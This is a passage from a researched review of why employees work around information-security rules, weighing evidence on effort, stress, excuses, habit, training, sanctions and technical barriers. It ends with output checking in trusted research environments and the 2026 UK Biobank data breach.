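| Rewards | 0.048 | 52% |
| Response cost | −0.331 | 39% |

Employees who find the rules burdensome tend to comply less, but the relationship is only moderate. Perceived burden is linked to compliance about as strongly as expecting punishment is, and clearly less strongly than attitudes and norms are.

However, attitude is a poor rival to effort as an explanation. Someone's opinion of a rule presumably already reflects the effort it takes, so part of the influence of effort may show up under attitude. The survey questions about attitude and intention are also similar. An employee who has just agreed that following the policy is a good idea is unlikely to say on the next page that she doesn't intend to follow it.

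The ranking also changes with the kind of rule. About half of the studies asked about security policy in general, and the rest asked about a particular policy, such as making backups or running anti-virus software. The effect size for normative beliefs was 0.631 in the studies of general policies and 0.198 in the studies of particular ones, while response cost rose slightly in strength, from −0.317 to −0.371. Of the nine factors that Cram and colleagues could compare in this way, response cost had the second-strongest relationship with following a particular policy, after the belief that a measure works. The change for response cost was not statistically significant, and the two groups contain different studies. But people work around particular rules, so the figures for particular policies are probably the better guide to workarounds, and they support the explanation based on response cost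 more than the overall ranking does.

The average for response cost is also less certain than its three decimal places imply. Judging from the statistical test Cram and colleagues applied, it appears to rest on six estimates, which varied more than chance would explain. Effort seems to matter a good deal in some settings and less in others. Habit isn't among the 17 factors, because the analysis left out variables that too few studies had measured.

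A meta-analysis of 92 published studies is less favourable to the cost account. It tested protection motivation theory, which holds that people protect themselves when they take a threat seriously and believe they can do something about it. When it estimated the influence of all the theory's variables together, it found no support for response cost as a predictor. The strongest predictors were people's confidence that they can carry out a measure (self-efficacy) and their belief that it works.

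The two results are compatible. Employees who feel able to use an encryption tool probably also find it less of an effort, so effort can be correlated with noncompliance and still explain little more once confidence is taken into account. If so, some of what employees call effort would really be uncertainty about how to do what the rule requires. The studies in the larger analysis also included people protecting themselves at home, where they have no employer's rules to put up with.

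Even a strong effect of response cost would not have shown that people have a compliance budget, because a plain cost-benefit account also implies that fewer people follow a more burdensome rule. The compliance budget account differs in claiming that the burden of one rule reduces compliance with others, and an average correlation between response cost and compliance cannot show whether this happens.

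### Stress as a link between burdens and breaches

Research on security-related stress comes a little closer, because it concerns the load that security requirements place on employees rather than the effort a single precaution takes. D'Arcy, Herath and Shoss (2014), in *Understanding Employee Responses to Stressful Information Security Requirements*, surveyed 539 employees about requirements that were burdensome, complex or ambiguous. Their results suggest that the stress of such requirements leads to moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that their usual moral standards don't apply to a particular act, and that this makes them more likely to break the rules.

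D'Arcy and colleagues regard moral disengagement as a way of coping with the emotion rather than with the problem. An employee who can't reduce the number of rules can at least stop feeling bad about breaking them. In the compliance budget account, she stops complying because the total burden is too high, whether or not she feels justified. If the stress account is right, two employees with the same burden should behave differently when only one has come to think breaking the rule is acceptable.

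D'Arcy, Herath and colleagues (2018) repeated the study with a different kind of sample and found the same pattern, as reported in *Employee Moral Disengagement in Response to Stressful Information Security Requirements*. They recommended that later studies use other measures of stress and more rigorous designs. This is sensible, since a second survey with the same questions would repeat any fault in them. FORRT, a project that tracks repeated studies, lists no other replication in its atlas, and two of the three original researchers took part in this one.

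Later surveys complicate the explanation somewhat. In a survey of 488 employees of Chinese enterprises, Chen, Liu and Lyu (2022, *Understanding employees' information security–related stress and policy compliance intention*) found that security fatigue linked stress to weaker intentions to comply, which suggests that fatigue and stress are partly the same explanation. Huang, Lin and Hsu (2024, *Effects of Stress and Self-Efficacy on Information Security Policy Compliance*) found that uncertainty about security requirements was associated with higher self-efficacy, which raised the intention to comply. Perhaps employees who have to keep up with changing rules learn more about them. If so, the compliance budget would count some useful demands as burdens, because it adds all the stresses of security into one total.

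### Following employees from day to day

A single survey compares different people, who may differ in many ways besides their stress. In *Predicting employee information security policy compliance on a daily basis*, D'Arcy and Teh (2019) instead used experience sampling, in which people answer questionnaires repeatedly during their ordinary lives. In their study of 138 professionals, security-related stress was associated with frustration and fatigue. Both emotions were associated with neutralisation, the use of excuses that make a breach feel acceptable.

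Repeated answers from the same employee let researchers compare her with herself. If she makes more excuses for breaking security rules on a stressful Tuesday than on a quiet Wednesday, dislike of her employer can't be the reason, because it was presumably the same on both days. But something else that changed between the two days could be, such as an urgent deadline on Tuesday. The deadline might have made the rules feel more stressful and also given her an excuse to break them, even if neither the stress nor the excuse caused the other.

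D'Arcy and Paul Benjamin Lowry of City University of Hong Kong surveyed professionals across the United States over time. According to the University of Delaware, they found that people's moods and emotions vary from day to day and influence their security behaviour. This makes it harder to explain noncompliance by fixed traits such as carelessness, and is consistent with the view that a person's compliance threshold shifts over time.

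The strain need not come from security. *Employees as a source of security issues in times of change* (2023) followed people working from home during the COVID-19 pandemic and linked both technological and non-technological factors to violations. A limit on compliance that falls when life is difficult would explain this well. However, sharing digital devices at home seemed to weaken the effect of daily stressors, though the researchers had expected the opposite. A model that simply adds up burdens would not have predicted this either.

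These studies show that burdens, feelings and excuses rise and fall together, which supports the general idea of limited tolerance, but they don't show whether the burden of one rule reduced compliance with another. To test that, researchers would need daily records of which requirements used up each employee's patience and which ones she then ignored.

### Excuses, sanctions and habits

Siponen and Vance applied neutralisation, an idea from criminology, to security policy in 2010. An employee who shares a login to win a contract might say she had no choice (the defence of necessity) or that she owed it to her team (an appeal to higher loyalties). According to the online appendix to the 2014 stress study, both excuses are close to a form of moral disengagement, so the research on stress and the research on excuses are partly about the same thing under different names.

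Neutralisation competes with the compliance budget as an explanation of what people tell interviewers. Someone who says "I had no time to do it properly" may be accurately reporting a lack of time or giving an excuse she thought of afterwards. Neutralisation research also describes the metaphor of the ledger, in which people feel that their good conduct has earned them the right to a lapse. An employee who says she has put up with enough security for one week might be describing an exhausted budget or claiming that right.

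The explanations can also work together. Employees can break a rule because following it takes too much effort, and use an excuse to avoid feeling guilty. Researchers could separate the two by changing one at a time. For example, a company could tell one group of employees that a deadline doesn't justify sending files unencrypted, and give another group a faster encryption tool. If the message reduced unencrypted sending as much as the tool did, excuses would matter more than the compliance budget explanation implies.

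Deterrence, the use of likely punishment to prevent violations, fits easily into a cost-benefit account because avoiding punishment is a benefit of complying. The pooled surveys suggest that the likelihood of getting caught matters much more than the severity of the penalty. In studies of particular policies, the effect size for severity was only 0.044, close to zero. This is hard to reconcile with a calculation of expected loss, in which doubling the penalty should have the same effect as doubling the chance of receiving it. The result makes more sense if employees consider penalties only when they think someone will notice.

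Employees' excuses may further limit deterrence. *Believe It or Not*, a study of why employees intend to comply, cites Siponen and Vance's argument that fear of sanctions can't prevent every violation because employees rationalise what they do. The wider evidence is mixed. *Everyday Cyber Security in Organisations*, a literature review for the UK Cabinet Office (Ertan, Crossland and colleagues, 2018), reports that the effects of rewards and sanctions depend partly on their size and on the surroundings, and that some research found little effect of either.

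Habit is a more direct challenge to the compliance budget, because employees acting out of habit don't decide each time whether a rule is worth the effort. Ertan and colleagues report a 2012 study by Vance and others in which habit played an important part in compliance. They add that people don't always use computers with conscious intentions, so employees may do something unsafe without thinking about the consequences. But a habit may well have begun as a judgement about effort. An employee who once found the approved route too slow may keep avoiding it years after the company has made it faster.

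Habit and the compliance budget predict different effects of time pressure. Under the budget explanation, a deadline lowers the employee's limit for compliance, so even a reliable person may drop a burdensome rule. Pfaff and colleagues (2024) argue in *Between Habit and Control* that automatic behaviour outweighs rational choice under time stress. If they are right, someone who always encrypts files should become more dependable under a deadline, or at least no less so, while people who have only just learned a rule should find it harder to remember.

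### Colleagues and missing knowledge

The 118 interviews at the multinational showed how a manager or a team can turn a shortcut into normal practice. Such norms are a rival explanation to the compliance budget when employees in different teams face the same burden but behave differently. Norms can also complement the budget explanation when colleagues change the burden, for example by making someone who insists on the rule feel awkward. The surveys record what employees believe others expect, so they don't establish how much of the effect of norms is real influence. Employees who comply may simply assume that everyone else approves of complying.

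Not knowing a rule is a different problem from running out of patience with it, and including employees who have never heard of the rule in a test of the compliance budget would make the result harder to interpret. An employee who knows the rule but not what it protects against will see little benefit in following it, so her lack of knowledge changes the cost-benefit calculation rather than replacing it.

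One participant in Ophoff and Renaud's study doubted that many employees were still ignorant about security, and compared the problem to eating and exercise, where many people know what is good for them and do the opposite. Ophoff and Renaud also caution that people's reasons for complying aren't always the reverse of their reasons for not complying. A person may follow a rule because she believes in it and break it because a drive is missing. The 2017 meta-analysis by Cram and colleagues is therefore of limited use for explaining workarounds, since it excluded studies whose outcome was misuse or other noncompliant behaviour.

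### Weak measures and circular reasoning

Ertan and colleagues call the evidence on everyday security behaviour "inconsistent and poor", mainly because most studies lack theoretical grounding and critical reflection. The measurements are also weak. Of the 25 studies in the 2017 meta-analysis, 21 measured what employees intended to do, and only five measured "actual compliance" (one measured both). Even those five measured it by whether employees agreed with a statement such as "I comply with the policy".

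Results can differ depending on whether a study measures intended or reported compliance. Rewards had a small positive relationship with reported compliance (0.193) but a negative one with intended compliance (−0.274). Cram and colleagues had enough data to make this comparison for only one other factor, self-efficacy, where the difference was not significant. The meta-analysis of 92 studies found that the link between intention and behaviour was strongest in workplace and compliance settings, which is somewhat reassuring. It is less so if the behaviour was also self-reported, because people who say they intend to comply have good reason to say that they do.

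Asking about causes and outcomes in the same questionnaire tends to inflate the relationship between them, since a person in a bad mood may answer everything gloomily. The 2017 analysis also included only articles from peer-reviewed journals, which may be less likely to publish weak or absent effects. Relying on volunteers can distort the results in the other direction. Employees with no patience left for extra tasks are probably the least willing to fill in a questionnaire, especially repeatedly, so those with exhausted budgets may be missing from the data.

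Cram and D'Arcy have since gone further in *Barking Up the Wrong Tree* (2025), which reconsiders whether research should use policy compliance as its outcome at all. A record of compliance can mislead, as it would about the NIST employees who gave up their laptops.

Better measurement of behaviour would not remove the circularity in the compliance budget. Suppose following the rules takes an employee 18 points of effort. If she follows them all, her limit must be at least 18, and if she stops, it must be lower. Either result fits some limit, so a single observation can't count against the model. Several observations can, provided her limit stays roughly the same. If she refuses at 18 points one week and complies at 22 the next, with the same workload, the model has failed. A defender could reply that her limit rose, but without separate evidence of the rise, this only restates what she did.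 The interviews behind the original 2008 paper can't provide that evidence, because participants were explaining choices they had already made.

The rival explanations can also be made to fit any violation after the fact. One can always say that an employee who broke a rule saw too little benefit in following it, was more tired than she realised, or had a habit that nobody had noticed. Measuring the supposed cause before the behaviour solves this problem for the rivals, as it does for the compliance budget.

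### A test of spillover between rules

No study appears to have tested whether a new burden reduces compliance with an unrelated security rule at work. The CAPTCHA experiment by Reeves and colleagues perhaps comes closest, since it imposed one security chore on participants and then examined another, but they weren't deciding how much more effort to make for their employer.

A large company could run a proper test on the encryption of outgoing files. Document labels would be a bad choice for the new burden, because they might remind employees which files are confidential and so increase encryption. An extra login to the room-booking system would have no such connection. The company could assign teams at random to three groups:

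- one gets the extra login;
- another gets an equally long and annoying chore that has nothing to do with security, such as choosing an accounting code for each booking;
- the last gets neither.

Before the start, employees would rate the effort of each existing security rule and how close they felt to having had enough. The mail system would record who encrypted files before, during and after the change. Researchers would calculate the spillover by subtracting the change in the group with no new burden from the change in the group with the login:

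spillover = (after − before, with the extra login) − (after − before, with no new burden)

If encryption fell from 80 to 68 per cent with the login and from 80 to 77 per cent without it, the spillover would be a drop of 9 percentage points (12 − 3). The other three points would have some cause common to both cases, such as a busy season.

If the login alone reduced encryption, that would support a budget specifically for security. If the accounting chore reduced it equally, that would suggest a general shortage of time or patience. If neither had an effect, that would count against the budget's central claim, at least for burdens of that size. The ratings would also help test the claim, since employees who had said they were near their limit should stop encrypting first. Screen locking would help to identify fatigue, and removing the login after three months would show whether people went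 back to encrypting or had formed a new habit.

To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop from 80 to 70 per cent in the share of employees who encrypt, the experiment would need about 290 people in each group. Because colleagues influence each other, assigning whole teams would raise that number to about 550, assuming teams of ten and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each team. To protect customers during the experiment, the company could have the mail system record each employee's choice and then encrypt any file left unprotected.

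## Whether less effort, training, sanctions or technical barriers raise compliance

Employers rarely know why an employee stopped encrypting files, but they must still respond. They can make the rule easier to follow, explain it better, punish employees who break it, or install a technical barrier that leaves them no choice. Each remedy addresses a different cause, so one that works for one rule may do nothing for another.

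### Removing effort

Passwords are the clearest case of an authority deciding that its own rules were too demanding. According to *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (2024), every version of NIST's guidelines before 2017 recommended regular password changes. Under the 2017 version, systems "should not" require changes at fixed intervals, but must force one if there is evidence that the password has been compromised. The current revision, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), changes "should not" to "shall not", which in NIST's usage means the practice is prohibited rather than discouraged. It also prohibits composition rules, which require a mixture of character types such as capitals, digits and symbols.

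NIST explained the 2017 change by saying that people choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to replace them, and that the replacement often resembles the old password. It objects to composition rules for a similar reason. Someone who would have chosen "password" is likely to choose "Password1!" when the system requires a capital, a number and a symbol. *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix to NIST's guidelines, adds that breached password databases show less benefit from these rules than experts had expected, and that the burden on memory is severe.

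In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) tested how much protection forced password changes give, using the password histories of more than 7,700 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina. Starting from an old password, their program found a later one in 41 per cent of accounts when it could make many guesses, and in 17 per cent when it could make only a few. Forced changes would therefore still have kept an attacker with only a few guesses out of most accounts. The true percentages may be lower, because the researchers could compare only the passwords they had cracked, which were probably weaker than the rest. Zhang and colleagues also point out that they had no comparable system without expiry, so they couldn't tell whether expiry had made people's passwords weaker.

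Instead of the old rules, NIST relies mainly on measures that take users little or no effort, such as limiting the number of guesses and storing passwords in a form that is hard to crack. Systems must also reject commonly used passwords and explain why. Not everything has become easier, since a password that is the only protection for an account must now have at least 15 characters.

Dropping a rule ends violations of it by definition, but it is unclear whether people then take more care over the remaining rules, as the compliance budget predicts. NIST's reasons for dropping password rules concern the strength and usability of passwords and don't settle this.

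One university's experiment with its password policy at least shows that people will respond to an offer of less effort. In October 2016, University College London began letting stronger passwords last longer, from 100 days for the weakest permitted to 350 for the strongest. Becker, Parkin and Sasse report in *Stronger Password, Longer Lifetime* that the average lifetime rose from 145 to 170 days in the year from February 2017, because people gradually chose stronger passwords.

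The effort of choosing stronger passwords achieved almost nothing, because the weakest permitted password could already withstand guessing through the login page and none could withstand an attacker who had stolen the password database. During the 16-month study, 66 per cent of users had to reset a password. Users with 300-day passwords were four times as likely to forget them as users with 100-day passwords, although they also had three times as long to do so. The university's reminders led people to change their passwords an average of 22 days early, so they lost nearly as much time as the average user had gained. Becker and colleagues concluded that the policy was counterproductive, even though users had done what it encouraged them to do.

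Employers can also be slow to remove a rule after the reasons for it have gone. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security dropped password expiry from its recommendations in 2020. *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues, 2023) reports three surveys of German companies over the following three years. In 2023, 45 per cent of participants said their companies still used expiry, mainly to increase security or because some stakeholders required it. The researchers recruited participants through the office's newsletter, so companies that pay less attention to its advice may well have kept the rule more often.

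Other changes keep the rule but remove the work of following it. Single sign-on does this for logins, but only on the systems it covers, so employees who have it can still have more passwords than they can manage.

A security step can also become part of something people already want to do. Password managers, for example, make logging in quicker by filling in passwords automatically. NIST requires systems to accept them and cites evidence that people who use them are more likely to have strong passwords.

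Reducing effort works less well if the step depends on the user's judgement. Some login systems used to show a code on two devices and ask the user to approve the login if the codes matched. Approving took one tap, so people could do it without comparing the codes. Attackers exploited this by sending requests until someone approved one to make them stop. NIST no longer accepts the method and requires the user to transfer the code from one device to the other. It deliberately restored some effort because otherwise nobody could be sure that the user was paying attention.

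### What training can and cannot change

Training addresses ignorance of a rule or the reason for it. Organizations usually provide it as an annual online course and measure its success by the share of staff who complete it.

For *From Compliance to Impact*, Haney and Lutters (2023) spent a year following the security awareness team at a US government agency of about 5,000 people. They interviewed the team, two managers and nine other employees, attended events and read the team's reports. The team's leader described how staff took the compulsory course: "Click, click, click, click, done". A colleague said staff finished it so that their supervisors would leave them alone.

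The team tried to do better by holding quizzes with sweets as prizes, inviting outside speakers, and giving advice that people could also use at home. Because employees were sending personal information to their private email accounts and ignoring emails and posters, the team put on a Shakespeare parody called "To Send or Not to Send". After each act, the leader explained the problem in plain language and suggested what to do instead.

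Some results were encouraging. Fewer people clicked on links in simulated phishing emails, and the click rate stayed low when the team made the emails more sophisticated. Staff also reported more suspicious messages. People can learn to recognise fake emails, and reporting one presumably takes little time, so these are tasks where training should help.

The other evidence is weaker. The half-day security events drew 200 to 300 people, about 5 per cent of the agency, and two-thirds of the 21 people who gave their reasons for attending said they wanted training credit. The awareness team chose the nine employees the researchers interviewed, four of whom worked in security. The study had no similar agency for comparison, so the improvement in phishing results might have had another cause, such as the real attacks on the agency some years earlier.

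Awareness managers elsewhere also find interest easier to measure than behaviour. For *What Keeps People Secure is That They Met The Security Team*, Hielscher and Parkin (2024) interviewed 15 full-time awareness managers at large European organisations. The managers aimed to get employees actively engaged with security and treated positive feedback as a sign of success. Such feedback doesn't show whether employees comply, since someone who enjoys a talk about encryption may still send files unencrypted.

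Hielscher and Parkin also found that the managers had few ways to help employees who were willing to follow the training but couldn't. At the multinational that issued too few encrypted memory sticks, for example, teaching everyone to use one would not have fixed the shortage.

A hypothetical example shows how much this limits training. Suppose that, out of 100 employees, 40 follow a rule, 30 know it but find it too burdensome, 10 know it but have no working tool, and 20 have never heard of it. If a course teaches the rule to all 20 and they then behave like the other 80, half of them will comply. Compliance rises from 40 employees to 50, but so does the number who knowingly break the rule. A second course would raise compliance further only if it made the burden seem more worthwhile, and it still couldn't help employees without a working tool.

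### When sanctions stop working

Sanctions penalize people for breaking a rule, and monitoring makes the penalty more likely. The agency that Haney and Lutters studied suspended the accounts of employees who didn't finish their annual training. This is close to the ideal case for a sanction, because a computer can identify everyone who missed the deadline, and those employees can fix the problem by taking the course. But the agency could check and enforce only completion, and many employees did no more than complete the training.

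Most procedural rules are harder to check. Hielscher and Parkin cite research on the economics of security management which found that rules aimed at people need comparatively expensive follow-up enforcement. A ban on sending files to private accounts is quick to write, but someone then has to review the alerts, identify each file, and decide whether the sender had permission.

The surveys discussed earlier suggest that employees respond more to the chance of being caught than to the severity of the penalty. If the number of investigators stays the same, that chance falls as more people break the rule. In a hypothetical company, the security team can investigate 20 rule-breakers a year, chosen at random. Each receives a penalty that an employee would pay $3,000 to avoid, and following the rule involves effort and delay that she would pay $500 a year to avoid.

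| Employees breaking the rule | Chance of investigation in a year | Expected penalty for each |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | $1,500 |
| 120 | 17% | $500 |
| 600 | 3% | $100 |

A new employee who considers only her own interests will follow the rule if 40 people break it, but if 600 do, she saves $400 a year by joining them. The break-even point is 120 rule-breakers. Below it, rule-breakers stop because of the threat, which increases the risk for those who continue. Above it, each new rule-breaker makes the others slightly safer. The same rule, penalty and team can therefore produce high or very low compliance, depending on how common violations already are.

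With 600 people breaking the rule, the company would need 100 investigations a year, or a penalty five times as severe, just to raise the expected penalty to the $500 it costs an employee to follow the rule. Its managers would also have to punish people for doing what most of their colleagues do, possibly with a manager's approval. Making the rule easier to follow could be cheaper. If following it cost the employee $90 instead of $500, the current expected penalty of $100 would be enough.

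The calculation assumes that employees know the odds, which they don't. A well-publicised case can make them overestimate the risk for a while. But they also work every day with colleagues who have broken the rule for years without trouble, and that is convincing too.

Punishment can also reduce what the security team learns, because an employee who expects a penalty for sending a file to the wrong place has a reason not to report it. The agency's chief information security officer described once wanting fewer incidents but now wanting "more better-reported incidents", meaning that people recognised when something had gone wrong. Haney and Lutters also cite earlier findings that punishment and excessive appeals to fear can damage long-term attitudes to security, and advise using both carefully.

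### Where the pressure goes after a block

A technical barrier avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on employees' knowledge, willingness or fear of sanctions. If the mail system blocks attachments to private addresses, employees can't send them. This is a large advantage over the other three approaches when a single violation could cause a disaster.

But the barrier doesn't remove the reason for the behaviour. The password system at the University of North Carolina prevented people from reusing a password for a year, but many then chose passwords close to their old ones, as the 41 per cent result shows. Zhang and colleagues measured what people did under the block, but not how many did it because of the block. That would have required records from before the block or from a similar system without one.

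To measure displacement, a company would have to count the blocked behaviour and its likely substitutes over the same period. In the invented example below, a company blocks attachments to private email accounts and records how many files leave by each route in a month.

| Route | Before the block | After the block | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private email | 400 | 0 | −400 |
| Approved transfer service | 100 | 350 | +250 |
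| Exceptions granted by the security team | 0 | 60 | +60 |
| Unencrypted memory sticks | 50 | 100 | +50 |
| Total | 550 | 510 | −40 |

In the full table, most files moved to the approved service, which is a good result, but one in eight moved to memory sticks and another 40 disappeared. Some of those 40 may never have needed to leave the company, but others may represent work that employees gave up, or may have gone by a route that the company doesn't record. A report on private email alone would miss all this and show complete success. Comparison with a similar company without the block would help to show which changes the block caused.

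The 60 exceptions also need monitoring. An exception process lets the company block a route without stopping urgent work, but it creates a new queue. If the security team is slow, employees have the old problem again. If the team approves everything to clear the queue, the barrier only adds a form to what employees were already doing.

Such a table leaves out resentment and any loss of compliance with unrelated rules, such as when compulsory labels led the fictional insurance employee to give up encryption.

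The order in which a company makes changes probably matters. Most employees will have an alternative if the company provides a quick approved method before blocking the forbidden one. If it blocks the forbidden method first, they will spend the intervening weeks finding their own workarounds, and some will keep using them after the approved service arrives.

### Measuring friction before it becomes habit

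All four approaches work better if an employer knows where a rule gets in the way, and ordinary records contain much of this information. University College London could have used its logs of password changes and resets to identify, without asking anyone, the 27 per cent of users who had reset their passwords at least twice. The logs also showed that users with more resets chose weaker passwords.

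The most direct measure is the time from when an employee needs something to when she can use it. Filling in a request for access may take five minutes, while the approval takes four days. The typical time can miss the slow requests that are most likely to produce a workaround, such as two that take three days when the other 18 take ten minutes. Timing the forbidden alternative also helps, since an approved transfer that takes ten minutes will seem slow to someone who can email the file in one.

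Refused and abandoned requests show where people may have worked around the rules. Suppose 200 employees begin a request for access, 150 submit it and the security team approves 120. The team's approval rate is 80 per cent, but only 60 per cent of the employees who began a request got access. Some of the 50 who gave up may have realised they didn't need it. The best way to find out is to call a few of them, and a few of the 30 whom the team refused, and ask how they finished the work. They will answer honestly only if they trust that the call won't lead to disciplinary action.

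A fall in requests for exceptions can mean that people no longer need them or that they have stopped asking. Comparing requests with the amount of work that should generate them, such as the number of projects with outside partners, helps to distinguish the two. If projects double and requests halve, people have probably stopped asking for exceptions they still need.

Employees can also say directly what doesn't work, but at the multinational some felt that nobody acted on their reports. NIST's current guidelines require online services to give users a way to complain about logging in that is easy to find and use, and to assess whether those complaints are resolved. An employer could apply the same standard to its own rules by recording how many reports get an answer, how long this takes, and how many lead to a change. A new channel will probably increase the number of complaints at first,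 but that wouldn't in itself mean security had declined. One manager at the US agency recalled that "we thought not getting negative feedback was good".

These records are most useful when combined. The leader of the agency's awareness team wanted to compare training records with phishing results, lost badges and files sent to the wrong place, to see whether the people involved were too busy, inattentive or badly trained, but the team never had the resources to get far.

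An employer could check how each new rule is working after about a month, before people have settled on a workaround. It could also ask recent hires which steps their colleagues told them to skip. If several name the same step, the team is already teaching the workaround to new members.

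## Scientists working under strict data-transfer rules

Most studies of workarounds concern offices and hospitals, where staff routinely send files. Some scientists, however, work in an enclave, a protected computing environment that data may not freely leave. In Britain, researchers who study confidential health, tax or census records often use a type of enclave called a trusted research environment. Scientists at US nuclear-weapons laboratories work under similar but older rules, with much harsher penalties.

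### How a result leaves a trusted research environment

In *The UK Biobank breach shows the need for data management training*, Green and Ritchie compare a secure research system to a reference library, where people can read the books but not borrow them. An analyst can log in and work with detailed records about individuals, but can take away only results, such as tables or charts, and only after somebody has checked them.

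*Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024), a guide for the organisations that run these environments, describes the steps. The researcher puts her file in an agreed place and notifies the checkers. One checker approves or rejects it, and the guide recommends that a second then look at any file the first has approved. If they reject the file, they send comments, and she can correct it and resubmit it. Most British environments also let her ask for an exception to a rule if the result is important and reveals nothing about anyone.

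Checkers look for results from which a reader could learn something about a particular person. A table with only one person in a category is an obvious case, but two harmless-looking tables can cause the same problem. Suppose a researcher releases a table showing that 12 patients in a village earn £30,000 on average, and later a revised one that leaves out the only patient over 65 and shows 11 patients earning £28,000. Anyone can then work out the missing patient's income:

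12 × £30,000 − 11 × £28,000 = £52,000

A researcher who considers only the second table may well think a refusal pedantic.

### Complaints about delay

Researchers complain that checking takes too long and that they know little about why. Some told the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation that checks were taking longer than before, and that checkers now wanted full reports where the relevant sections used to be enough. Users of one environment reported significantly longer waits without any clear explanation, according to the regulator's *Processes*. The regulator suggested that environments publish how long each stage takes.

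*Trusted Research Environment Survey 2024* (Welpton, 2025) summarises a survey by the Economic and Social Research Council, which funds social science in Britain. Researchers with access to data found the procedures for bringing files in and getting results out the most unclear and bureaucratic part of the work. Many believed that getting access took more than 12 months. Over 80 per cent found their training valuable, so they weren't hostile to security as such. The invitation, UKRI's *Trusted Research Environment User Experience Survey (ESRC)*, addressed people who already used a trusted research environment, so the results probably underrepresent anyone who had given up on getting access.

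Ritchie, in *Data holder perspectives*, puts the wait for an application at between a week and six months. That range may cover a shorter part of the process than the 12 months in the survey. But Welpton also found that researchers often didn't understand the whole process or how long each part should take, and this uncertainty can make a delay seem longer.

Ritchie reports that PhD students are advised against certain types of analysis, and that researchers on short contracts turn down work because of the wait. Like the NIST employees who returned their laptops, they give something up without breaking a rule.

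Comparable refusal rates don't seem to exist. Green and colleagues found little agreement on what data services should measure, and the number of refusals was only one of the measures suggested at a 2024 meeting of 20 practitioners from 15 organisations. They also describe why refusals and delays can multiply. Checkers may have an incentive to be overcautious, presumably because others would blame them for a harmful release, while a needless refusal harms the researcher. Response times also tend to lengthen towards the limit the service has promised, so a generous limit can make the service slower.

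Researchers also add to the checkers' workload by submitting several versions of the same table or leaving out information the checkers need. Reviewing whole papers can supply the missing information but gives checkers far more to read. Green and colleagues recommend checking only the statistics and training researchers to present them properly.

### Breaches and workarounds

Green and colleagues think data services can reasonably assume that researchers aren't smuggling data out inside their results. The more ordinary breaches they describe happened in environments that used to release results quickly for researchers to discuss with colleagues, then required a second check before publication. Researchers mostly followed this rule, but regularly presented results in public that had not passed the second check. Their guide calls these cases mistakes. Some may have been workarounds by researchers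 who had a conference talk to give, but the guide doesn't describe their reasons.

The guide also mentions two cases in which researchers asked to release results on subjects clearly different from the ones they had permission to study. Green and colleagues think that such breaches, when they aren't simple errors, are most likely where changing a project's scope is slow and cumbersome. This is what one would expect from the research on offices, but two cases are too few to confirm it. The guide says little about people who refuse to follow the guidelines for preparing results, except that "there are always some". A data service can retrain them, delay their requests or withdraw their access.

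Sometimes it isn't clear whether a researcher has broken a rule. For example, a researcher might show a colleague on the same project an unchecked table over a video call so that neither has to wait for it to be checked. Some services allow this, some ban it, and many have no clear policy, so a call that is good practice in one service can be a workaround in another. Green and colleagues consider the risk negligible because the colleague can't search the data and usually sees no names.

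UK Biobank, a charity that holds genetic and medical data on 500,000 volunteers, let approved researchers download the data to their own systems until late 2024, according to Financial Express' *Medical data of half a million British volunteers put up for sale*. It then required them to work on its online platform. The Croatian news site tportal reports in *Zdravstveni podaci pola milijuna Britanaca ponuđeni na prodaju na kineskoj Alibabi* that researchers signed an agreement not to download the raw data, but that nothing technical prevented them from doing so.

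In April 2026, sellers offered Biobank data on the Chinese shopping site Alibaba. The British technology minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament that an accredited organisation had downloaded the data legitimately, while Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, said the individuals had clearly breached their contract. Even if the download was legitimate, offering the data for sale was misuse for gain rather than a workaround.

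Uploading copies of the data to code repositories, where programmers store and share their work, is closer to a workaround. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* reports that most researchers had complied with instructions to delete data, but that Biobank still barred some who had left participants' data in private repositories. Green and Ritchie find it understandable that researchers upload data without much thought, since universities reward collaboration and rapid sharing. Some researchers may not have known they were breaking a rule, in which case the upload was a mistake rather than a workaround.

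According to Wonkhe's *data security is a question of trust*, Biobank permanently banned the three institutions involved in the sale, but everyone else lost access too. More than 20,000 researchers were still locked out in November, when Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that Biobank would reopen in stages, with stricter vetting and more active monitoring. The new platform has manual checks on file downloads and logs users out after 15 minutes of inactivity, the same interval that annoyed ten of the NIST diary-keepers. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to a session that covered, among other things, what they could take off the platform.

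### Researchers as partners or suspects

Desai and Ritchie (2010), in *Effective researcher management*, argued that data services should treat researchers as an active part of the security system rather than as a threat to the data. They thought this would make the system more efficient and more secure. They also warned that relying on technology while taking a fundamentally negative view of people can bring about the outcomes the system's designers want to avoid.

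The argument is strongest for output checking, where the researcher knows how she produced a table and the checker may not. A researcher who understands the risk can remove a problem before submitting the file or explain why a suspicious-looking number is harmless. But if she sees the checker as an opponent, she has reason to do only the minimum needed to get the file released.

Welpton and Ritchie (2012), in *Incentive-compatibility in data security*, expressed the conflict in economic terms. In the formulas below, V is how well a person or organisation fares, U means "depends on", and the signs show whether each item helps or hurts:

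V(data owner) = U(research +, control −, risk −)

V(researcher) = U(research +, control −)

Controls cost the owner money and take up the researcher's time. But only the owner's formula includes risk, so only the owner benefits when a control reduces it. Welpton and Ritchie wanted researchers to see a risk to the facility as a risk to themselves, and to feel able to admit mistakes.

The Biobank closure gave all its users a reason to care about security, because a breach by one group stopped everyone's research. But each user can do very little to prevent another closure, since following the rules herself doesn't stop the other 20,000 from breaking them. She may therefore resent the new controls even if she agrees with their purpose.

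To show that their approach worked, Welpton and Ritchie reported that an audit had found researchers monitoring themselves, and that the number of data owners using their service had risen from two to six in a year. The increase shows that owners trusted the service, but it doesn't show that researchers broke fewer rules. The assessment also had no comparison group, and the service's own staff helped make it.

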